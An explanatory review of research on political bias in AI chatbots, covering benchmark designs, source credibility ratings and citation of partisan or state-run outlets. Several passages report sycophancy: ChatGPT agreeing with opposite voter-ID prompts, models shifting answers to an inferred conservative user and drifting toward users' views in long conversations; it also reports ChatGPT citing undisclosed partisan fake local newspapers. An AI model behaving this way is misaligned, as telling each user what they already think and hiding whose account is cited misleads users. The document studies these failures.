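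The Post's coding also doesn't account for what an answer concludes. A reader commenting on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a model that always mentions both sides and always chooses the left-wing policy. The Post would have scored that model as perfectly balanced. People also don't always want to hear both sides. Gemini gave both even when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest.

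### Essays, speeches and posts

People often ask chatbots to write something, but rarely ask for an opinion in 30 words. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests chatbots with writing requests. It combines 212 political issues with 3,916 writing templates, both taken from real chatbot conversations, to make 2.49 million prompts. The templates keep users' spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about". A model then classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals.

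Eight models from late 2024 behaved much alike. GPT-4o-mini, for example, usually wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but favourably about gender-inclusive language, though both issues divide Americans. The team compared the texts on 20 issues with the views of voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. On 17 of these issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap between the models and voters was about 0.3 for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans. The models opposed the death penalty by a wide margin, while Democratic voters were evenly split. The comparison covered only 20 issues, though, which the team chose because voter data existed for them.

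This result supports the conservative case because it shows that the lean isn't only a product of quizzes. The Swedish study used the same method and got a less clear result.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They took 107 policy propositions, most of them from online tools that match voters with parties, and combined them with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, which produced 148,302 texts across the six models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts. The team has prepared 540 texts for people to classify as a check but hasn't finished that work.

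With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions. Most of Grok's texts gave only the case in favour on 50 propositions, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38. When told to argue for a proposition, each model did so in 83% to 93% of its texts on average, and when told to argue against one, in 97% to 99%.

The team scored each model from −2 to +2 on each proposition and measured its average distance from each party's position. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but the differences were small, and none remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a finding that most chatbots sit near the centre of Swedish politics.

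That headline is stronger than the evidence, for two reasons. First, the distance measure works badly for a model that mostly writes neutral text. The parties' positions are all −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that scored zero on everything would be one point from every mild position and two points from every strong one, so the party with the mildest positions would come out closest even though the model had no lean. GPT's distances, which run from 1.52 to 1.78, may largely reflect this.

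Second, some of the "neutral" prompts may not have been neutral. The team's example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which calls for only one side. That could explain why no model wrote mostly against any neutrally framed proposition. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which looks more like going along with the prompt than like centrism. Bruinsma and colleagues also warn that the absence of negative majorities may come from the wording and choice of propositions.

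Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. Its answers were also more favourable than the others' to deportation and to prison sentences for children. Yet overall, Grok was almost equally far from the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main centre-right party. An average over 97 propositions can hide a clear slant on the dozen or so that a campaign is about.

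### Why GPT looks left-leaning in one test and neutral in another

The most useful evidence comes from the LessWrong essay, whose author reran the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results were similar under the Post's instructions, and the author then removed the restrictions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left | Claude Opus 4.8: only left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
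| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit probably matters because 30 words leave room for an answer or a survey of the arguments, but hardly both. The effect of the other instructions is more surprising, since none of them mentions politics. The author suspects that the line "Do not give the essay a title" had an effect because it implies that the model is writing an essay, and essays often argue for one side. The differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error, so this remains a guess.

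Unlike the earlier steps, the last one changed the set of questions rather than the model's behaviour. The author kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-coded answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-coded one. This removed the question about conquering territory, for example. It's reasonable not to call a model left-wing for opposing conquest, but the 30% threshold is a choice, and a different one would give a different figure. The 34% is therefore probably the fairest single figure to compare with the Post's 80%.

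In the final version of the rerun, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers. That is not far from the Swedish result, where neutral text dominated on 72% of propositions. The Swedish team allowed 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per text, enough for several hundred words. Differences in length and instructions can therefore explain much of the conflict.

The tasks also differed, because the Post's questions about whether the country should do something call for a verdict, while a policy brief or an analysis calls for a description. The wording of the Stanford questions may also push models toward one answer. One of them asks whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and few people of any party would say they oppose academic freedom.

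Whether an answer counts as left-wing probably also depends on the country. Single-payer healthcare is a left-wing cause in the United States, but conservatives in many other rich countries accept something like it. The language of the prompt may also affect a chatbot's slant, since *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality shifts with it.

The Post labeled an answer "both" if it contained even a single phrase from each side. A Swedish text that made any argument had to be roughly balanced to count as "neutral", but descriptive and unclear texts also counted as neutral. Neither scheme would reliably detect a slight tilt in a text that otherwise covers both sides fairly.

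To look for such tilts, the essay's author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers more strictly. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, though only 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a left-wing preference in 29.5%. The judges come from the same companies as the models they judged, which could bias their scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 original labels, and the author checked samples by hand. So GPT-5.5 usually presents both sides but often tilts left, which fits the Swedish result and is a much milder fault than the Post's figure suggests.

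Differences in model version may explain some of the gap. The Swedish team used "GPT Chat Latest", a name that OpenAI can reassign to a new model at any time. But version differences can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was in both tests. In the Post's test, it gave only left-wing arguments in 70% of its answers, while the Swedish team couldn't tell whether it was closer to one party than another.

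### NewsBench and the voter-ID pair

These tests mostly measure how a chatbot responds when the user has expressed no view. But users often express one, and a chatbot that agrees with everybody can look slanted in either direction. NewsBench, published in May 2026, contains a good example.

NewsBench comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor and former head of news at Meta, founded the company with Robbie Goldfarb, another former Meta executive, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI*. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that it started with $3 million from investors. Brown complains in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that AI companies are "grading their own homework". Forum AI also has an interest in the results,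 because alarming ones advertise the need for its services.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test in which the company gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news topics. AI judges graded the 12,542 answers for accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources. Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. This still leaves a fair amount of disagreement, and the test's categories are themselves contested.

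| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a factual error | 9% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Direction of neutrality failures | 16 left for each right | 5 left for each right | 13 left for each right | 4 right for each left |

Almost a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality. The ratios in the table show only how those failures split between left and right, so a chatbot that failed once in a thousand answers, always to the left, would have a worse ratio than ChatGPT.

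Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources. This figure is a poor measure of slant because it combines all three. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources.

About 15% of all answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. For answers on foreign policy the figure was 35%, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Claude cited the *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. More than 45% of answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer or consulting firm. Both Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, which sells ammunition, in answers about liberals' views of gun regulation. Such citations are a fault, but they don't show a lean to the left or the right. Claude had the best average score for sources but still made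 errors in two answers out of five.

Search results can still affect a chatbot's political answers. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which Japanese party best suited various invented voters. When the voter held left-leaning views, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on those issues. The researchers attribute this to the material available on the web. Testing a model without web search could miss this kind of lean.

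The voter-ID example is a pair of prompts. One states that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it.

| Chatbot | "Protect democracy" | "Threaten democracy" | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Agrees | Agrees | Follows the user |
| Grok | Agrees | Disagrees | Fixed slant to the right |
| Claude and Gemini | Discuss it without endorsing it | Discuss it without endorsing it | Even-handed |

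Researchers can distinguish a fixed slant from agreement with the user only by comparing a chatbot's answers to both prompts. The second prompt alone would have made ChatGPT look left-wing and Grok right-wing, while the first alone would have made both look right-wing. Averaging the scores from both prompts would have made ChatGPT look neutral, although it told each user what that user already thought.

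If more of Forum AI's prompts had a left-wing framing than a right-wing one, a chatbot that agreed with every prompt would seem to lean left. The mix of prompts can't fully explain the results, since Grok answered the same ones and leaned right. But ChatGPT's 16-to-1 ratio may reflect both a real slant and a habit of agreeing.

Other research suggests that many models adjust their political answers to the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on the Political Compass and two other instruments when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, the models moved right, and those that had started furthest left moved most. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology, which would be a different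 problem from a lean that every user gets. However, the correlation between a model's starting position and the size of its shift is fragile because it is based on only six models, and a model that starts further left also has more room to move right.

Political slant may get worse in long conversations. The company Vetto used a model to simulate users with varied politics in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. The tested models failed mainly by drifting towards the user's views under sustained pressure. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last. This is one company's benchmark with a simulated user and AI judges, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. A model may also do well in such a test simply because it rarely changes its position. Still, the results suggest that a model that gives balanced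 single answers may not stay balanced through a long conversation.

Paired prompts also have limits. *Clash of Languages* uses Anthropic's scheme and subtracts one side's refusal and hedging scores from the other's to show whether the model is more reluctant to help one side. A model that refuses both requests would show no gap, so the individual scores matter too. A model can also help both sides equally on request and still lean one way by default. On Anthropic's own test, as eWeek's *Anthropic* reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, yet Grok differs clearly from the other two on other tests.

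### Could the left-leaning answer simply be the accurate one?

On some questions the evidence favours what Americans call the left. The essay gives tariffs as an example. Economists have found that tariffs tend to do harm. Most Republicans used to cite that research, but a chatbot that repeats it now sounds like a Democrat. Climate change and vaccines raise the same problem. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to be truthful leaned left, though they say their own data can't settle the cause. If accuracy explained the whole lean, removing the lean would make chatbots less accurate.

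Accuracy can't explain the whole lean, because many of the questions in these tests have no factual answer. Evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder, for example, can't settle whether a state should execute people. Hall told Schaul that answering most political questions means adding one's own values to the facts. GPT-5.5's endorsement of abolishing the electoral college depends on such values. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* also suggests a cause unrelated to accuracy. Developers train models hard to avoid bigotry, and slurs often appear alongside ordinary conservative opinions in the training data, so a model might learn to avoid both. None of the studies above tested this explanation, but it is plausible.

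Quizzes, readers' ratings and the Post's count of arguments record only which side an answer favours or seems to favour, so they can't separate accuracy from slant. Other study designs can at least begin to separate the two.

One approach is to grade accuracy and neutrality separately, as Forum AI does. ChatGPT and Claude leaned left to a similar degree, but Claude made errors more than four times as often, so a left-wing lean doesn't by itself indicate an accurate chatbot. This test is weak because it covers only four chatbots and many of the errors concern things like share prices. Counting which side the political errors favour would be a better test. Forum AI gives only one such case, which could easily be chance. In it, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all overstated how expensive American childcare is compared with other countries.

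Another way to test for bias is to keep the facts the same and change only the names. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this with international conflicts, using pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. An accurate legal analysis should reach the same result for both scenarios in a pair. However, a model might have some reason to find a scenario less believable for one country, so a rejected premise is more ambiguous evidence of bias than a different verdict. The same method would work for political parties, by attributing the same invented scandal to each of two parties.

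A third design measures a model's knowledge before assessing its responses. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested ChatGPT on statements about German parties. ChatGPT rejected a disproportionate share of those about the AfD, a far-right party, even when it lacked the knowledge to tell whether they were true, so accuracy can't explain those rejections. A simple left-wing slant may not fully explain them either, because ChatGPT challenged statements about parties at both ends of the political spectrum more often than statements about centrist parties, although its knowledge of them all was similar. It may have learned to challenge statements about controversial parties in general, and about the AfD most of all.

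## How chatbots rate news outlets and choose which to cite

Most of the language models that researchers have tested rate right-leaning news outlets lower than professional raters do. It's harder to tell how much this affects the sources chatbots cite, because a chatbot can cite only the pages its search finds. Some publishers block chatbots, and some topics have little reliable coverage. Chatbots also rely on untrustworthy sites. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, ChatGPT repeatedly cited a network of fake local newspapers that promoted Democrats.

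### Earned and unearned preferences

If a model rates left-leaning outlets above right-leaning ones, the model may be biased, or the left-leaning outlets in the sample may be more reliable. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing outlets that experts consider equally reliable. In the example below, experts and two models score ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

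| Outlets | Experts' score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 left-leaning | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 2 left-leaning | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 right-leaning | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| 8 right-leaning | 40 | 45 | 35 |

Model A gives left-leaning outlets an average score of 69 and right-leaning ones 51. It gives the same score to any two outlets that the experts score equally, so the 18-point gap comes entirely from differences in the outlets' expert scores. Model B's averages are 74 and 41, a gap of 33 points. Differences in expert scores also account for 18 of those points. The other 15 reflect a preference that the expert scores don't justify, since Model B scores left-leaning outlets 15 points above right-leaning ones with the same expert score.

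The matched comparison is a better test of bias than the averages, which on their own make both models look biased. But it depends on the experts being fair. If they unjustly marked down right-leaning outlets, Model A's ratings would contain the same error.

### Asking models for a score

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compares models' credibility ratings of news sites with experts' ratings. The version published in 2025 covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yang and Menczer gave each model only a site's web address and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The expert ratings came from a set that other researchers had combined from six sources, including NewsGuard, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check.

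A rank correlation of 1 means that two raters put the outlets in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model scored, the average correlation between two models was 0.79. Between a model and the experts, it was only 0.50. The models probably agree with each other because their training data overlaps, so a user who checks one chatbot's rating of a newspaper by asking another may get the same mistake from both.

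To look for political lean, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 of the sites and used an estimate of whether Democrats or Republicans were likelier to share each one on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' score from the model's score, then compared the average difference for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4 and o1-mini, both from OpenAI, did not. (The paper's abstract claims a liberal bias in all nine, which goes further than its results.)

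The size of the preference is less clear. For most of the models, Yang and Menczer report only a test statistic, which shows how unlikely the difference is to be due to chance. With more than 2,600 sites, even a small difference could be statistically significant.

Subtracting experts' scores from a model's scores is also a rougher method than comparing outlets that experts rate equally. Model A in the example treats such outlets alike, but its scores stay closer to the middle than the experts' scores do. Subtraction would give it an average of −3 for left-leaning outlets and +3 for right-leaning ones, which looks like a right-wing bias. The same problem is likely with real models that agree only loosely with experts, because the left-leaning sites in Yang and Menczer's data had higher expert ratings on average. Subtraction is therefore more likely to have hidden some left-wing preference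 than to have created the appearance of one.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, judged against NewsGuard's ratings, the models it covers tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning outlets as reliable. The research that the America First Policy Institute cites suggests the same tendency. By the raters' own standards, at least part of the models' preference for centrist and left-leaning outlets therefore seems unjustified.

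The main weakness of Yang and Menczer's test is that it had chatbots judge news outlets from their web addresses alone, which they don't normally do. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A chatbot that could read the page would be less likely to make that error. Another weakness is that the models date from 2024.

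### Changing only the outlet's name

A model's stated ratings may not match its choices. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, took 3,855 news events from AllSides, which gathers one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right on each event. They asked twelve models to pick one of the three articles, hiding the outlets' names in some runs and showing them in others. They also swapped the names, so that a right-leaning article might carry the name of a left-leaning outlet.

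Most of the models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names made them choose right-leaning articles less often. Models would still choose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The preference was weaker in smaller models.

This experiment separates the effect of the outlet's name from the effect of the writing, which asking a chatbot for a score doesn't do. But Khan and colleagues didn't match the outlets on reliability, so they can't tell how much of the preference is unjustified. An outlet's record is a reasonable guide when a reader can't check a story.

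The origin of the preference is also unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appear in common training data alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appears with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC do, yet it ranks low and they rank high. The preference therefore can't be a simple effect of frequency, but the training data could still be the cause, because a page that mentions Fox News alongside journalistic standards may be complaining about the outlet.

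A source preference can leave the user with a worse result. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that search on a user's behalf for things such as products, hotels and research papers. When an item from a favoured source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the sources were swapped. News has no comparable list of requirements, so a similar effect on readers would be harder to measure.

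### What a masthead does inside a model

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir and a telescope, and added the names of eight newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies. They then asked the model whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and recorded how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

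In the main model tested, from Alibaba's Qwen family, the chance of a "Yes" ranged from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for the *New York Times* (counting only "Yes" and "No" answers). The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, but with so few outlets, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.26. The model also overrated the right-wing *Daily Mail*, placing it above the left-wing *Daily Mirror*, which Media Bias/Fact Check ranks higher. This error runs against the usual pattern.

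Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The masthead affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing, and it outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models tested. A reputable outlet with a badly sourced article still got a "Yes" on balance, and a tabloid with a well-sourced article still got a "No".

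Liao and Cao conclude that models defer to the outlet over the evidence. That seems too strong, because their question was about the source. One well-sourced article wouldn't change a sensible person's mind about whether the *National Enquirer* is a trustworthy news source. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cited specific sources or records, the model answered from the text, and the outlet's name had almost no effect. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the name's extra influence.

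Khan and colleagues had much less success telling their models not to favour any source. The instruction did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The studies used different models and tasks, but the wording may also matter. Unlike "judge by the evidence", "don't be biased" doesn't tell a model what to do and leaves it to work out what bias would be. Song and colleagues also reduced source preference, using a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions about particular sources.

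The more original part of *Brand-as-Memory* traces the preference to particular layers of the model, which process its input in sequence. Liao and Cao copied the internal activity from a run with one masthead into a run with another, and found that the credibility judgement forms around layers 19 to 21 of 28. It forms at about the same relative depth in a model from another family. They could also weaken the judgement directly, which cut the masthead's advantage by 41%. This would be a crude remedy for political bias, because it weakens a model's justified doubts about the *National Enquirer* along with any unjustified ones about other outlets.

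### When two sources disagree

A chatbot that searches the web will often find pages that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source affects which version a model accepts. They asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about fictional people, companies and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Each question came with two tables that differed in one detail, such as the location of a company's headquarters. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals.

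The researchers measured how much attributing the tables to sources changed a model's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gave one table a 50% chance of being right when neither table had a source, and 65% when that table was attributed to a newspaper and the other to a social media user. The newspaper's advantage would be 15 points. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first table.

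Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Across all the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Preferring government agencies is sensible for facts such as a date of birth, which a civil registry would record. It could be a serious weakness in a dispute between a government and its critics, but the study didn't cover such disputes.

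Repeated text easily overturned the models' preference for institutions. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's table, even though the second copy added no evidence. Repetition shifted the result by 30 points on average. When two users vouched for a single copy, the result shifted by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table.

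Telling the models to consider the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training of one small model worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved most of the model's original preferences.

These experiments are simpler than real web searches. Two web pages seldom contain exactly the same table, and a search tool could easily remove duplicates. The models also had to pick from fixed answers without reasoning first, and they were smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots. But they still preferred institutions when they were allowed to reply that the question couldn't be answered.

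### Whether the expert ratings are fair

Many conservatives reject the expert ratings that these studies depend on. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) offers some evidence about why. It compares three models' credibility ratings of 27 American outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and with a YouGov survey of public trust in each outlet.

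| Comparison | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Models and Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check and Democrats | 0.72 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check and Independents | 0.77 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check and Republicans | −0.47 |

If anything, Republicans tended to trust the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates worst, although with only 27 outlets the Republican figure isn't statistically significant. A model that copied the site's ratings perfectly would therefore rate outlets more like a Democrat than a Republican. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that some of what others call left-wing bias in models may be agreement with experts.

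That explanation works for studies that compare models with the public, but not for Yang and Menczer's result, because they measured how far the models departed from the experts. A model that copied the experts perfectly would have shown no lean in their test.

The models may also have seen the ratings during training. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations. A high correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check, including the one in *Brand-as-Memory*, may therefore partly reflect memorisation, so it isn't independent evidence that the ratings are right.

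Republican distrust doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, either, because people can distrust an accurate newspaper whose politics they dislike or trust an inaccurate one whose views they share. Yang and Menczer note in the raters' favour that different rating organisations mostly agree with each other, and that the combined ratings of people from both sides of politics agreed strongly with the experts' in an earlier experiment. In the YouGov data, the views of the public as a whole also had a correlation of 0.70 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

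Still, raters might agree because they share professional habits or politics. A more convincing check would be to have a politically mixed panel fact-check a random sample of stories from each outlet, with the outlets' names removed. None of these studies did that. Until one does, the fairest conclusion is that many models rate right-leaning outlets lower than the main raters do, and that the raters are probably more accurate than either party's supporters.

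### What chatbots cite

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI tools cited about four web pages per answer, while the first page of ordinary search results had about ten links. Of all the sites that turned up, 37% appeared only in AI answers.

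On Media Bias/Fact Check's left–right scale, the average cited site was left of centre for every AI tool and for Google and Bing. A chatbot could therefore cite mostly left-leaning sites because it drew on what search engines rank highly, even if its model did not lean left.

The averages are rough, however. Nearly two-thirds of the queries were about entertainment, society or sport. Wikipedia made up almost a third of the rated citations, and about half of the ratings gave only a category such as "left-centre", which the researchers replaced with a typical score. The researchers also call Grok the least neutral tool, because only 16% of its answers had citations that averaged exactly the centre of the scale. That measure doesn't show which way Grok leaned or how far, and 82% of its answers cited no website.

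ChatGPT was more likely than Google or Bing to bring up the news agencies Reuters and AP. The search engines were more likely to bring up CNN, *USA Today* and the conservative opinion site Townhall. These differences don't fit a simple political pattern.

Publishers' decisions can matter more than anything in the model. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots for 14 days in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using 2,100 questions drawn from BBC stories that were typically less than a day old. They asked the chatbots to cite their sources, and the BBC was an obvious one to cite.

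| Chatbot | Answers that cited the BBC | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 90.4% |

The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work. Companies that comply will cite it less, so the lower citation rates of GPT-5 and Claude don't show that they rate the BBC poorly. Both still answered most of the questions correctly, so they must have found the same facts elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok may cite the BBC more because xAI is less scrupulous about such restrictions, not because Grok's search is better.

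The same caution applies to counts of conservative citations. The Media Research Center and other conservative critics base their arguments on tallies of the outlets that AI products use, sorted by political lean. The America First Policy Institute cites a share of under 1% for right-leaning outlets, but the meaning of that figure depends on how many right-leaning pages the models had to choose from, which an ordinary tally doesn't show. If such outlets made up 1% of the pages that the search returned, the model added no bias of its own. If they made up 20%, the model discarded nearly all of them, and critics could then ask whether it treated equally reliable left-leaning pages the same way.

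The language of a question can also distort the choice of sources. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a chatbot put Indians at 10–12% of the world's merchant sailors, the figure in English-language sources, instead of the 7% in a BBC Hindi story. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors arose because the search found the wrong page or nothing useful.

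A well-chosen source helps little if it doesn't support the answer. In the 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and Gemini did worst. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

### Fake local newspapers and foreign propaganda

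Chatbots cite some poor news outlets, which complicates the criticism that they exclude too many. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper. The chatbots disclosed that such a site was partisan in only one answer.

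NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings, but NPR found much the same problem a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

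The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a close House race. The ten belong to a group of 37, identified by the security firm VisionHeight, that mostly promotes Democrats. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products did not promote the sites.

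A likely reason models are stricter with established right-leaning outlets than with sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon is that their training data contains thousands of opinions about a famous outlet such as Fox News, while a new site has only its name and appearance to go by. Schuster and colleagues built fictional newspapers from common American titles, such as "The Herald" with a place name in front, and the models preferred these papers to individuals. A campaign site with a name like the Kalamazoo Beacon may benefit in the same way.

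A partisan site can still report a candidate's policies accurately, so an answer that cites one isn't necessarily false. The harm is that users can't see whose account they are reading. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they find it easy to tell what is true. This is the best argument for displaying reliability ratings beside answers, although raters can't warn users about a new site until they find it.

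Foreign propaganda had less success in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard researchers. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though NPR held them to a stricter standard. A chatbot could fail by leaving a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. Because the standards differed, the failure rates are only loosely comparable.

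The chatbots were less impressive at choosing sources. NPR also counted links to state-controlled and state-aligned media, and found that AI answers mostly cited these outlets about as often as search engines linked to them. Forum AI also found citations to foreign state-controlled outlets in its much larger test. Chatbots can evidently reject a propaganda outlet's false story and still cite that outlet for something else.

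### Flooding or gaps in coverage

NewsGuard tends to attribute such citations to deliberate flooding, in which propagandists publish so much material that search engines and models are bound to pick some of it up. The other explanation is that chatbots cite bad sites when a topic has hardly any good coverage, which researchers call a "data void". Yang and Menczer warn that a model that has to answer a question on such a topic may amplify obscure, unreliable sites.

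If flooding is the main cause, chatbots should cite bad sites even on topics that good outlets cover well. If gaps are the main cause, chatbots should cite them mostly on local or obscure questions and stop once better pages exist.

The Kalamazoo Beacon fits the second prediction better. Sixteen is a small number of stories, and they could reach the top of an answer only because few other pages compared the candidates' affordability plans. Suzgun and colleagues also found that failed searches clustered around very local details and little-known names. The good results in NPR's propaganda test also support this prediction, if the narratives it used were prominent enough for fact-checkers and news agencies to have answered them.

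Flooding could plausibly work, however, because repeating a claim once was enough to reverse the preferences of all the models in *Whose Facts Win?*. A network that publishes the same claim on several sites could therefore gain an advantage over a single site. The network that NPR investigated used at least a limited form of this repetition. Each of the ten candidates had a second site devoted solely to them, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. Nobody has shown that this repetition affected ChatGPT's answers.

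Neither explanation accounts for the difference between ChatGPT and Google. Both companies' products searched the same web, with the same fake newspapers and the same lack of local reporting, yet Google's avoided the fake newspapers. How a company filters and ranks pages must therefore matter too, and OpenAI could presumably improve how it does this.

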